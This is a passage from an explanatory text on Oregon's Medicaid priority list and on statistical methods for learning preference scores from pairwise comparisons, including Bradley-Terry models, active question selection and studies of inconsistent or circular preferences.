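The weights imply some surprising trade-offs. Appendicitis is now among the fatal conditions, with a weight of 40, and routine dental examinations count as prevention, with a weight of 95. If an appendicitis operation gets 20 points for impact, a dental examination with the same effectiveness and need outranks it with only 9. The commission intended to favour prevention and the management of chronic disease because these keep people from reaching a crisis. The commissioners in 1991 put the rescue of dying patients first and their successors put it sixth,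 so the rule of rescue was hardly a fixed public preference that the first formula had failed to record.

The commissioners adjusted fewer than 5% of lines by hand under the new method, down from 70%. The drop is weak evidence that the formula matches public priorities, because the commission both set the category weights and judged the results. The new order also had little effect on patients. DiPrete and Coffman expected the set of unfunded services to stay virtually the same, and a treatment's place above the funding line does not affect its coverage unless the line moves. The line has not moved since 2012, because the federal government would not let Oregon cut further.

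### The end of the funding line

In 2022 the federal government renewed Oregon's wider Medicaid agreement until September 2027, but required the state to stop using the list to limit benefits by 1 January 2027. By 2022 few disability advocates supported the list. In 2024 a committee of the state's House of Representatives backed a bill to ban the use of quality-adjusted life years in the ranking. Terdal was among the bill's supporters.

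Sandoe, the state's Medicaid director, asked federal officials in December 2025 whether Oregon could carry the list over into its ordinary Medicaid plan. They answered in January 2026 that it could not. Oregon may still use the list as guidance on whether a treatment is medically necessary, but it may not refuse a treatment because of its rank. A bill to change state law accordingly failed in the 2026 session, but the Oregon Health Authority (2026) had already told legislators that it would make the change without a bill.

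Wilson's *Notice of Intent* (2026) sets out the state's draft plan for ending the old system. Lines 1 to 470 of the 641 remain funded until the end of 2026, and the state will continue to cover everything it covers now. It will also cover the treatments in the unfunded lines that the commission's successor, after a review in 2025, considers medically necessary. Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Health Plan (OHP) Benefit Update Project* mentions people with tension headaches and fibromyalgia among those who will benefit. Oregon Health Authority's *Notice of intent* (2026), published in May, proposes replacing references to the list with "clinical coverage criteria" from 1 January 2027. The state aimed to submit the changes by October, which would give federal officials until about the end of December to decide.

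Wilson estimates that the extra treatments will raise the state's payments to its health plans by 0.7%. So in its last years the funding line excluded very little that Oregon would otherwise have had to pay for. From January the state will decide whether each treatment is necessary for a given condition, without comparing it with treatments for other conditions. But Griffith (2026), in *Sustainable Medicaid Funding Advisory Group Meeting Notes*, records a comment that medical necessity will be much more difficult to define without the list, and that administrative law judges will end up deciding it by assessing what providers recommend.

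## Learning a score from pairwise comparisons

Oregon's telephone ratings produced some deductions that can't have been what anyone meant. With pairwise comparisons, people give no ratings at all, and an analyst works out the numbers from their choices in four steps:

1. Choose the pairs. Each attribute has to differ in some of them, because a tenant who compares only flats in buildings with lifts reveals nothing about what a lift is worth.
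2. Collect the choices and hold some of them back.
3. Fit a model to the rest, which means finding the scores that make those choices most probable.
4. Use the fitted scores to predict the choices held back in step 2.

### From percentages to distances

People who answer the same question twice don't always give the same answer, and they change it more often when the two options are close. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, used this inconsistency to measure how far apart two things are. In his model, how good an option seems varies from one occasion to the next around a typical value, following a bell curve, and the person picks whichever option seems better at that moment. The more often A wins, the further apart the typical values must be. In the simplest version, all options vary equally and independently, and

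s(A) − s(B) = √2 × z,

where z is the point on a standard bell curve that has A's share of the wins to its left.

Thurstone tried the method on crimes. According to *Thurstone's Crime Scale Re-Visited*, 266 University of Chicago students compared 19 offences in all 171 possible pairs. *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* reports that 75.4% of them considered forgery more serious than bootlegging. This percentage corresponds to a z of 0.69, so the formula puts forgery 0.97 above bootlegging.

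The percentage here comes from many students each answering once, rather than one student answering many times. Thurstone recognised that this requires an extra assumption, which he thought safe unless prejudice splits the group. If three quarters of the students were certain that forgery was worse and the rest were certain of the opposite, the formula would still return 0.97, even though no student thought the two offences were close.

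In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model with a simpler formula, now the usual choice:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B))).

The gap between two options' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that people choose one over the other. Suppose people choose film A over film B 80% of the time. The odds are 4 to 1, so the gap is ln 4 = 1.39. If they choose B over film C 70% of the time, the odds are 7 to 3 and the gap is 0.85. The gaps add up to about 2.2, or odds of 28 to 3, so the model predicts that people will choose A over C 90% of the time. Thurstone's formula predicts 91%, so the choice of model hardly matters here. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026) explain in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* that the two models differ only in the shape they assume for the random variation.

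That prediction requires no comparisons of A with C, but making some would test the model. If A beat C only 75% of the time, no three scores could reproduce all three percentages. Even if the model is correct, someone who knew the exact scores of A and B would still mispredict one in five choices between them, so 80% may be the best possible accuracy on such pairs.

Lopsided results give imprecise estimates of the gap between two scores. If A wins 99 of 100 comparisons, the estimated gap is 4.60, but if A wins 98, it is 3.89. One win matters much less near an even split, where 55 wins give a gap of 0.20 and 54 give 0.16. Thurstone therefore gave lopsided percentages less weight. If A wins all 100, no finite gap is large enough, and the analyst has to add a rule that keeps the scores finite. The model estimates gaps from how often people change their choice on a pair, so the answers of a tenant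 who never does so reveal only the order of the options, unless the options share attributes.

### Reaching flats that nobody has compared

The students supplied up to 45,486 choices, and these placed 19 offences on a scale. They would not have placed a twentieth, because each offence had its own separate score. To cover new options, the analyst replaces the separate scores with a weighted sum of attributes:

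s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

The Bradley-Terry formula stays the same, but the gap between two flats' scores is now the weighted sum of their differences on each attribute. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* notes that this is logistic regression on the differences, which any statistics package can carry out. Rent can enter as a number of euros, with a single weight, or as a separate yes-or-no entry for each of its levels. The second option gives the tenant's additive score its 8 unknowns.

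A few choices can then settle many others. The tenant's two choices between flats A and B put the value of a commute 30 minutes shorter at between €200 and €400 a month. If every euro matters equally, every minute matters equally, floor and lift don't affect the exchange rate between money and time, and the tenant made no mistakes, then 15 minutes are worth between €100 and €200. The two choices then determine which flat the tenant should prefer in all 108 pairs in the table where both flats have the same floor and lift status but one is cheaper and the other is closer to work. For example, the tenant should prefer a ground-floor flat at €800 and 30 minutes to one at €1,000 and 15 minutes, although the tenant was never asked about the ground floor, a rent of €800 or a 30-minute commute.

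The model's mistakes generalise just as widely. Someone who would pay €200 more to cut the commute from 30 minutes to 15, but not €400 more to cut it from 45 to 15, does not value every minute equally. The model would get the €200 trade wrong on every floor, with or without a lift.

### How many answers a full ranking takes

Even without any assumption about attributes, the tenant wouldn't have to compare all 2,556 pairs of flats, because transitivity settles many of them. But there are about 6 × 10¹⁰³ possible orders of 72 flats, and each answer can at best halve the number that remain, so a full ranking needs at least 345 answers, even if the tenant never makes a mistake. The tenant can come close to this minimum by adding the flats to a ranked list one at a time, comparing each new flat with the one in the middle of the list, then with the middle of the correct half, and so on. This never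 takes more than 377 answers.

An additive score reduces the work in two ways. Attributes that two flats share cancel out, so the 2,556 pairs contain only 955 different questions. The score also has only 8 unknown numbers, so it can't produce most orders of the flats. The 955 questions divide the possible sets of eight numbers into fewer than 3 × 10¹⁷ regions, each with its own order, and halving the remaining regions 58 times is enough to single out one.

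| Error-free answers for a full ranking, if each one halves the possible orders | The tenant's flats | Ten attributes with five levels each |
|---|---|---|
| No assumed structure | 345 | about 213 million |
| Additive score | 58 | about 1,500 |

213 million answers would take almost 300 years at ten seconds each and the working hours assumed earlier. The figures for additive scores are optimistic, because there may be no question that divides the remaining orders evenly, and people make mistakes. But few uses need the complete order. For example, finding the tenant a good flat doesn't require knowing how the worst forty compare with one another.

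### The bins are still there

The saving in the table comes entirely from assuming that the attributes' values add up, and someone who writes a points score gets the same saving from the same assumption. Asking for choices makes each answer easier to give, but it does not reduce the number of unknowns. If a learner allows every flat its own value, it can infer nothing about a third flat from a comparison of two others, beyond what transitivity implies.

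A learner that assumes additivity fails where the written score did. No separate points for floor and lift can fit the tenant with the bad knee, so more choices would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error. The closest additive score to the tenant's floor-and-lift table, by least squares, gives a lift 10 points on every floor, gives the top and ground floors equal points, and gives the middle floor one point more. This score implies that the tenant hardly cares about the floor, but in the table, moving from the ground to the top gains 10 points with a lift and loses 10 without.

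The held-back choices may not expose the error either. Only 24 of the 2,556 pairs set a top-floor flat against a ground-floor flat with everything else equal, and a random sample of 100 pairs has about a 39% chance of including none of them. The same error can lead to wrong predictions for other pairs, but differences in rent and commute will often hide it. An analyst who suspects an interaction should hold back pairs chosen to reveal it.

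The fix is also the same for both methods: score floor and lift together instead of separately. Having the choices helps here, because the analyst can fit both versions and see which predicts the held-back answers better. Someone who writes points has to notice the problem or collect choices to test the points.

More flexible models have the same difficulty. Benavoli and Azzimonti use Gaussian processes, which can learn curved and interacting preferences without a formula fixed in advance. Instead of additivity, these models typically assume that similar options have similar scores, so an answer about one flat is also evidence about similar flats. Other methods learn a function that takes both options and predicts the winner, without using scores. Such a function can represent circular preferences. But according to Benavoli and Azzimonti, it needs a lot of data to learn even that preferences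 are transitive, which any score guarantees.

### Choosing the next question

Some pairs reveal much more than others. We learn nothing by asking whether the tenant prefers a flat that is cheaper, closer and otherwise identical. In the Bradley-Terry model, the information in an answer is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one option wins. This is 0.25 for an evenly balanced pair, 0.09 when one option wins 90% of the time and 0.01 when it wins 99%. The information also depends on how much the options differ, since two identical flats are evenly balanced but we learn nothing from comparing them. The best questions therefore compare very different options that are about equally attractive according to the model, such as a cheap flat far from work and an expensive one nearby.

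In active learning, a program uses the answers so far to look for such pairs. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) applied this to driving. People watched two possible trajectories of a car and said which they preferred, and the program chose each pair so that the answer would rule out as much as possible of the set of weights that could still be right.

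Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, set out the rule in full. The program represents its uncertainty with 1,000 sampled sets of weights. For each pair it might show, it works out how much of the total probability each of the two answers would remove, and it picks the pair for which the smaller of these amounts is largest:

maximise min{ E[1 − P(x beats y | w)], E[1 − P(y beats x | w)] },

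where E is the average over the sampled weights w. Whichever way the person answers, the program then removes at least that much. If it knew only that 30 minutes of commuting were worth something between €0 and €800 to the tenant, it would offer a €400 difference in rent. Five error-free answers chosen like this would narrow the range to €25.

Finding the best pair to compare takes time, so Bıyık and Sadigh had their program prepare ten questions at once. The ten highest-scoring questions tend to be nearly identical, so their best method in principle starts with the 200 highest-scoring questions and repeatedly discards the less informative of the two most similar ones until ten are left. In a simulation described in Stanford's textbook, a car trained with such questions drove erratically at first, kept to its lane after 30 answers and avoided collisions after 70.

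*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) showed that the rule has a flaw. The rule uses only the average chance of each answer over all the sampled weights. If the two options are identical, every set of weights gives each answer a 50% chance, so the average is 50%. If half the sets of weights make the first option certain to win and the other half make the second certain to win, the average is also 50%. Both questions therefore get the highest possible score, although the answer to the first is worthless and the answer to the second eliminates half the sets of weights. The method had worked in practice only because the search usually stopped at another question before finding the useless one. Even then, it could ask questions that people can't answer, such as whether a robot should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

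The replacement measure is information gain, the program's uncertainty about the person's answer minus the person's own uncertainty. When the options are identical, both uncertainties are 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss, so the gain is 0. For the question that splits the weights cleanly, the program's uncertainty is still 1 bit but the person's is 0, so the gain is 1 bit. The program also uses information gain to decide when to stop, which it does when no remaining question is worth the trouble of answering.

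Bıyık and colleagues tested both rules on 15 people with two simulated tasks and 12 people with a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule, mixed together, without knowing which rule had produced each one. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings. In the simulations, they also preferred the behaviour the program learned from those answers. The groups were small, but the design was fair, and the older rule's mathematical flaw doesn't depend on the experiment.

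### Two attributes at a time

PAPRIKA, a commercial method invented by Paul Hansen and Franz Ombler, makes the questions easier by comparing options that differ in only two attributes. For example, the tenant might choose between paying €1,000 with a 45-minute commute and paying €1,200 with a 15-minute commute, everything else being equal. If the order of the levels within each attribute is already known, the tenant's table contains only 57 such trade-offs.

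Many of the 57 follow from the others. Suppose the tenant would pay €1,200 instead of €1,000 to cut the commute from 45 minutes to 15, and would accept the longer commute to get a lift. Then the tenant must also be willing to pay €1,200 instead of €1,000 for a lift, so the program doesn't ask. After each answer, it removes every question whose answer follows from those already given. At the end, it uses linear programming to find points that fit all the answers. According to 1000minds' *What is the PAPRIKA method?*, four attributes with three or four levels each require about 25 questions on average, which take most people less than ten minutes. The company sells the method, but the figure is plausible because there are few trade-offs and many of them imply others.

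Striking out questions in this way is valid only if the score is additive, which 1000minds says it assumes. The tenant with the bad knee can't give the order of the floors that the method needs, or answer a question about rent and the lift with "everything else being equal". The €200 difference between the two middle rents is worth 15 points, so the tenant would pay it for a lift on the top floor but not on the other two. If the question doesn't mention the floor, the tenant has to imagine one, and the program applies the answer to all three. A question that described the whole flat would let the tenant answer correctly, but it would be harder to think about. 1000minds points out that people often ignore some attributes when a question contains many.

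### When adaptive questions stop helping

A program that chooses its questions based on earlier answers uses its model both to interpret those answers and to decide what to ask next. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested what happens when the model is wrong. They focused on moral choices, such as which of two patients should get a kidney, where people's answers can be unstable and may not follow a simple formula.

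The researchers used simulated people, whose true preferences they knew exactly. Each simulated person had random weights on between 3 and 15 attributes and answered up to 50 comparisons. One program asked random questions. A second chose the pair closest to the point where its current model's prediction would switch from one option to the other. The third, a Bayesian program, chose pairs by information gain. All three fitted additive weights to the answers. The researchers measured how many of 1,000 held-back comparisons those weights predicted correctly, averaging over 50 simulated people in each setting.

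With stable, additive preferences, both adaptive programs did better than random questioning. The researchers then changed each person's preferences partway through the session. With five attributes, the Bayesian program usually recovered and overtook random questioning again. With ten attributes and a change after 20 or 30 answers, both adaptive programs did about as well as random questioning or worse for the rest of the session. They had chosen their earlier questions to estimate weights that no longer applied, and the old answers still influenced the new questions.

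When the simulated people's preferences contained interactions, all three programs became less accurate as the number of interactions grew. Adaptive questions kept their advantage only when there were few interactions compared with the number of attributes. The results were similar when people used attributes that the programs weren't given, like the dog that never appears in the tenant's listings. For people who followed if-then rules instead of weights, the Bayesian program did slightly better than random questioning when there were many attributes, but neither adaptive program did better when there were few.

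The Bayesian program remained better than random questioning even when people made large random errors in comparing the totals, as long as they weighed the attributes consistently. But if the weights themselves varied randomly from one question to the next, adaptive questioning was hardly ever better than random questioning.

Simulations can show that a method fails under given conditions, but not how often those conditions hold for real people. Keswani and colleagues suggest either giving less weight to early answers or including interactions from the start and dropping the unneeded ones during fitting. The first requires more questions, which adaptive selection was meant to avoid, and the second brings back unknowns that the additive assumption had removed. Mixing some random pairs into the session is a simple precaution, and the answers to them also test the model more fairly than answers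 to pairs selected using the model.

### Whether human values have few dimensions

All these methods learn quickly only if a few weights describe what people want. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a 2026 online post, conjectures that a few are enough to describe human values in general. It argues that evolution could shape behaviour only through a few narrow channels in the brain, so values that look complicated may vary along perhaps ten independent dimensions. The post says that learning them would be hopeless if they varied along a thousand.

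The numbers behind this come from a formula by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng for learning a reward function from demonstrations of expert behaviour. With a thousand dimensions and a long planning horizon, the formula gives a figure of at least 20 billion demonstrations. Using ten dimensions reduces that by a factor of about 200, to about 100 million, which is still far more than people seem to need when they learn what a friend cares about. But the formula gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, so it can't show that fewer would fail. The post's author expresses confidence in the direction of the argument but not in the figures.

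The post proposes a test in which researchers ask people many pairwise comparison questions about their values and track how well a model predicts the next answer. If values have about ten dimensions, the predictions should improve quickly and then level off at around 150 comparisons.

A levelling-off would be hard to interpret. A model of the tenant's flats with 8 unknowns will stop improving once it has estimated all 8, even if the tenant cares about other things, because the listings contain nothing more. Predictions also stop improving when the remaining errors come from people's inconsistency. To support the conjecture, the levelling-off would have to start at about the same point when researchers used much more varied questions and models with many more weights.

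The post's supporters point to language models in which a single internal direction seems to track how good or bad something is. One reader objected that a model may also have a single direction for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending one number. The direction is useful only to a system that has already learned what elephants are. Similarly, ten weights might be enough to describe how one person's values differ from another's, but recognising the attributes those weights multiply took an enormous amount of learning.

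## Errors in comparison data and how they show

Errors in comparison data can arise because people choose inconsistently, because the model misdescribes how they choose, or because the questions leave out something they care about. The Bradley-Terry model treats all of these errors as random variation, so an analyst has to look for each cause separately.

### Different answers to the same question

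*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people contradict themselves. Participants chose which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney, in 60 pairs per session, for up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their attributes in varying order to make the repetition harder to notice. In the larger of two studies, each of the six appeared twice per session, and the researchers analysed answers from the 52 people who completed at least half of the questions.

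They defined stability as the share of occasions on which a person made their more usual choice in a pair, so the lowest possible figure is 50%, for someone who chooses each option equally often. Average stability was at least 99% on three easy pairs, and 85.8%, 86.4% and 87.9% on three controversial pairs, which divided the participants. Only five of the 52 people never changed an answer on any of the six pairs. The abstract says that people changed around 10–18% of their answers to controversial pairs, but the averages for individual pairs imply 14% at most. Even so, someone who is 86% stable and is asked the same question twice will give different answers 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

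Closely matched options seem to explain people's inconsistent answers to repeated pairs better than haste does. On each of the three hard pairs, people took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds on average compared with 9.1. Boerstler and colleagues fitted weights to each person's answers and found that people were more consistent when the two patients' scores were further apart, with a rank correlation of 0.54 on the hard pairs. Part of that correlation is automatic, because the answers to the repeated pairs helped to determine the weights.

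Instability in close calls does little harm, since the Bradley-Terry model relies on it, but a person's weights may also change from day to day. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, logistic regressions from two of the same person's sessions agreed on 82.7% of pairs on average. Much of the disagreement comes from fitting a model to only 60 answers. When the researchers replaced people's answers with answers generated by a fixed rule without error, models from different sessions still agreed on only 89.3% of pairs. The participants' own inconsistency accounts for the remaining disagreement, about seven percentage points.

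The best way to find out why a person's answers are inconsistent is to repeat some pairs within a session and again on another day. If the answers vary as much within a session as between days, the person probably finds the options in those pairs about equally good. If the answers match within a session but differ between days, the person's weights have probably changed, and a model fitted to all the sessions may produce intermediate weights that the person never held.

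### Preferences that go in a circle

Suppose the tenant picks flat P over flat Q, Q over R, and R over P. No score can fit this cycle, since any ranking by score is transitive. One careless answer can produce a cycle, but so can a rule that the tenant follows perfectly. Suppose all three buildings have lifts, and the tenant always picks the flat that is better on more attributes:

| Flat | Rent | Commute | Floor |
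|---|---|---|---|
| P | €800 | 45 minutes | middle |
| Q | €1,000 | 15 minutes | ground |
| R | €1,200 | 30 minutes | top |

Cycles are not necessarily errors, because one person who judges by several criteria can end up in a cycle, a general point made by Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*. For example, if P beats Q on rent and floor, Q beats R on rent and commute, and R beats P on commute and floor, someone who picks the option that is better on more of these attributes will prefer P to Q, Q to R, and R to P.

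Cycles are easy to count when people answer every pair in a small set. In a survey described in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), each participant chose between all 28 pairs of eight patient profiles. If profile i wins wᵢ of its seven comparisons, the number of three-way cycles is

56 − Σ wᵢ(wᵢ − 1)/2,

where 56 is the number of ways to pick three profiles out of eight. Someone with a consistent ranking has no cycles, and the most anyone can have is 20. Someone who answered at random would have 14 on average, since a quarter of all triples form a cycle by chance.

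A count gives a narrow preference the same weight as a strong one. Jiang and colleagues also use the strengths of the preferences, and split them into a part that fits a ranking and a circular part. Suppose the tenant would pay €90 a month more for P than for Q, €60 more for Q than for R, and €30 more for R than for P. If each option had a single score, these three differences would add up to zero around the loop, but here they add up to €180. The method subtracts a third of that, €60, from each difference. The remaining differences are consistent, with Q and R tied and P worth €30 more than either. This is the closest ranking by least squares, but it accounts for only 14% of the sum of the squared differences (1,800 out of 12,600), so the tenant should not rely on it.

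A ranking is also still reliable for options that are far apart when the cycles involve only options of similar rank. Jiang and colleagues imagine a large group of gourmets who cannot agree on an order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, although nearly all of them prefer any of the luxuries to any of the fast foods.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same split to preferences between chatbot answers. Its model gives each answer a score and each pair of answers an extra term that can represent cycles. On a standard benchmark, the extra term improved the results of one small language model by 1.23%. That is weak evidence of cycles in people's preferences, because a more flexible model can fit better for other reasons. If cycles dominate, there may be no best option for a program to pick. Huang and colleagues therefore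 train towards a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats on average, much as a good player of rock-paper-scissors varies their choice.

### Rules of thumb

People who choose between kidney patients report using several shortcuts. Some count the attributes that favour each patient. Others use thresholds, such as considering whether a patient has any dependents but not how many. A model that adds a fixed weight for each dependent cannot represent such a threshold.

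Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, fit a model with two stages. In the first, the person simplifies each attribute. The model represents this with a curve for each attribute, which can be flat in places and steep in others but can't change direction. A threshold appears as a flat curve with a single step. The curves can also depend on the level of one other attribute. In the second stage, the person adds up the simplified values and compares the totals.

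The researchers tested the model on answers from 55 of the participants in the repeated kidney study, and on five simulated people who followed known rules of thumb. For each person, they trained the model on 70% of the answers and used it to predict the rest. The table shows how many answers it predicted correctly on average.

| Model | Smaller kidney study | Larger kidney study | Simulated people |
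|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage, best version | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Bradley-Terry | 90% | 78% | 77% |

The low figures for Bradley-Terry are puzzling, because a Bradley-Terry model with weighted attributes is itself a logistic regression. The two rows probably differ because of how the researchers set up the models. Logistic regression is therefore the fairer comparison. The two-stage model outperformed it by at most one percentage point with real people, and by four points with simulated people, who were known to use rules of thumb.

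For one participant, the two-stage model predicted 78% of the answers and logistic regression 76%, a difference well within the margin of error. But the two-stage model gave a much fuller description. According to it, this person largely ignored past crimes, treated one dependent as nearly equivalent to two, and considered the length of life gained only for patients with no dependents. In the logistic regression, a second dependent counted as much as the first. The two models predict almost the same answers in a survey where no patient has more than two dependents, but they could lead to different decisions about a patient with five.

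High accuracy on ordinary held-back pairs therefore can't show which description is right. It would be better to ask the person about pairs for which the two models predict different choices. Cousins and colleagues say that user studies still need to test whether people understand and trust the learned descriptions. The fitted model still gives each option a total, so it cannot represent the tenant who counts attributes and whose preferences are circular.

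### How much each choice matters

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no method can always identify the best language model from pairwise choices, however many it has, because the choices don't show how much is at stake. Here is the proof, with numbers added:

1. Language models M and N give different answers to two questions, one about medicine and one about style. M has the better medical answer, and N has the better answer about style.
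2. To one developer, the better medical answer is worth 100 and the better style answer is worth 1, so M is the better model by 99. To another developer the values are the other way round, so N is better by 99.
3. Both developers compare the two answers to each question. Both choose M's answer on medicine and N's on style, so their data are identical.
4. A method that uses only these data must return the same model for both developers, and that model is wrong for one of them.

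The tenant's choices between flats A and B showed roughly how much a shorter commute was worth because each one set that against a lower rent. The proof instead applies to comparisons between two answers to the same question, which is how developers usually collect them. A single choice between M and N as a whole would show which one the person prefers, but Whitfill and Slocum think it could take someone weeks to choose between two real language models.

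The Bradley-Terry model infers strength of preference from how often people choose one option over another. Whitfill and Slocum object that near-unanimous choices may only show that a difference is obvious. Almost everyone will prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and accurate health information to dangerous advice, so the model would treat the two improvements as equally large. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair of answers, so they don't provide the frequencies the model needs.

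Whitfill and Slocum instead asked annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. They collected values for more than 25,000 pairs, and the annotators said that giving a value took about 6–10% longer than only choosing the better answer. The annotators didn't actually pay, so the amounts may differ from what people would pay with real money.

To test whether the amounts helped, Whitfill and Slocum used pairs of language models that differed on only three questions, few enough for an annotator to say which model was better overall. In 401 trials, a method that used the amounts picked the preferred model 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for a method that used only the choices. Choices alone were usually enough, since the two methods disagreed in only 48 trials. In those trials, the method that used the amounts picked a model the annotator liked at least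 as much as the other 92% of the time, compared with 33% for the method that used only the choices. (The figures add up to more than 100% because some annotators liked both models equally.)

### One score for many people

Strength also matters when an analyst combines answers from people who want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that when the data don't record who gave each answer, the Bradley-Terry model ranks options by their average share of wins, provided every pair comes up equally often and each option has its own score. Voting theorists call this ranking the Borda count.

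Suppose 100 tenants compare three flats, X, Y and Z. Sixty prefer X to Y and Y to Z, and the other 40 prefer Y to Z and Z to X.

| Flat | Value to each of the 60 | Value to each of the 40 | Average value | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% |
| Y | 1 | 3 | 1.8 | 70% |
| Z | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 20% |

X has by far the highest average value, and a majority prefers it to each of the other flats. But the model puts Y first, because Y wins every comparison with Z. If the survey had left out Z, the model would have put X first, even though everyone's opinions of X and Y would have been the same. The 60 tenants could also put X first by pretending to prefer Z to Y. Y's share of wins would then fall to 40% and Z's would rise to 50%, leaving X ahead with 60%.

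Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students. Other content therefore gets a higher learned score, even though the grant information is very valuable to the minority who need it.

The learned ranking matches the average values if the hidden differences act like random noise that is independent and has the same distribution for every option. Otherwise, no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone, because comparisons don't measure how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that the average isn't always a good target either, since a few people with extreme preferences can dominate it.

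Their remedy is to learn a range of scores for each option instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that people disagreed about the option or used different criteria. The researchers tried this on a dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful of two chatbot answers and others the less harmful one. They calculated the share of the variation in scores that came from the answers, which was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data, and 0.53 when they mixed the two without labels. Another version of the method gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41, so the figure is better for comparing datasets than for judging one by itself. When an analyst knows who answered, or by what criterion, it is simpler to fit a model to each group and then decide openly how to combine them.

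### Several priorities in one person

A single person can also have conflicting priorities. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) describes two ways that comparisons of individual cases can then mislead. One involves priorities that apply to all the decisions together, such as treating people equally.

Their example, adapted here to housing, has two flats to give to two applicants, Ana and Ben. The person answering the questions gives 90% of the weight to equality and 10% to favouring Ana, who is a relative. When asked who should get the first flat, the person can't decide on equality alone, because equality favours Ana if Ben gets the second flat and Ben if Ana gets it. These possibilities cancel out, so the person picks Ana because she is a relative, and does the same for the second flat. A model fitted to these answers would give Ana both flats.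 By the person's own weights, that outcome is worth 0.10, whereas one flat each is worth 0.95.

Flanigan and Si prove that when a priority cancels out like this in every comparison, the answers contain no information about its weight, so asking more questions of this kind would not help. Points that someone writes for each applicant separately have the same limitation, although that person could add a rule of one flat per applicant. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to state their priorities first, then using comparisons to find the weight of each. They leave the details to future work.

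The other problem arises when people cannot decide but have to answer anyway. Flanigan and Si examined interviews in which 20 people talked through decisions about kidney patients. Eighteen showed signs of indecision, such as arguing back and forth, and one said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

Flanigan and Si simulated 40 people with random weights on five attributes to see how much harm forced answers might do. They tried three ways these people might answer when torn or indifferent. The table shows how much value the learned rule lost when it chose among five candidates, as a percentage of the difference between the best and worst choices.

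| How undecided people answered | Average loss | Loss in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Tossed a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed their most important priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Chose the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses are small, but a rule that decides who gets a kidney should also avoid occasional large mistakes.

Letting people answer "undecided" avoids these distortions and can speed up learning. If the tenant can't decide between flats A and B, we learn that their scores are close, which limits the possible weights from both sides, whereas a choice shows only which score is higher. In one set of simulations, where the largest possible error in the weights was 2, the error after 100 questions was 0.014 with the "undecided" option and 0.34 when the program discarded the undecided answers. With forced choices it was 0.16, even though those simulated people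 answered exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Letting people say whether they were torn or didn't care made almost no further difference. Flanigan and Si caution that real people may overuse "undecided" to avoid the effort of choosing, which the simulated people never did.

### Four checks to build into a survey

To find out how much a choice matters, or whether someone wants equality across cases, an analyst has to ask about it directly. Four inexpensive checks can help to detect the other faults:

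- Repeat some pairs on another day. If 82% of the repeated answers match, no model can be expected to predict more than about 90% of new answers to those pairs, because a person who gives their usual answer 90% of the time will match themselves 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. A model close to that limit has little left to learn from them.
- Offer an "undecided" answer, and use it when fitting the model. Include a few pairs in which one option is better on everything. Someone who is undecided about those is probably avoiding the work.
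- Have people answer every pair in a small set of options, and count the cycles. Random slips produce some cycles too, so simulate answers from the fitted model and count the cycles in those as well. If the real answers contain many more, a single score is probably the wrong model.
- Hold back some pairs for testing, including pairs on which rival models disagree. Work out the error rate for each group of respondents as well as for everyone together, because a model can do well overall while getting most of a small group's answers wrong.

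## Experiments that set scoring against comparing

The faults in comparison data are a reason to avoid comparisons only if ratings and points have fewer faults. In a handful of experiments, researchers have used both methods, either with the same people or with different people judging the same items.

### Accuracy and time

In theory, ratings should never do worse than comparisons, because an analyst can always turn ratings into comparisons. Someone who rates one flat 70 and another 60 has also shown which they think is better. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this argument in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, using seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They recruited 100 people for each task and randomly assigned each person either to give a number for every item, such as the age of a person in a photograph, or to see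 the items in pairs and pick the higher one, such as the older person. The researchers then converted the first group's numbers into comparisons, counting a tie as half an error.

| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when giving numbers | Time comparing | Time giving numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
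| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
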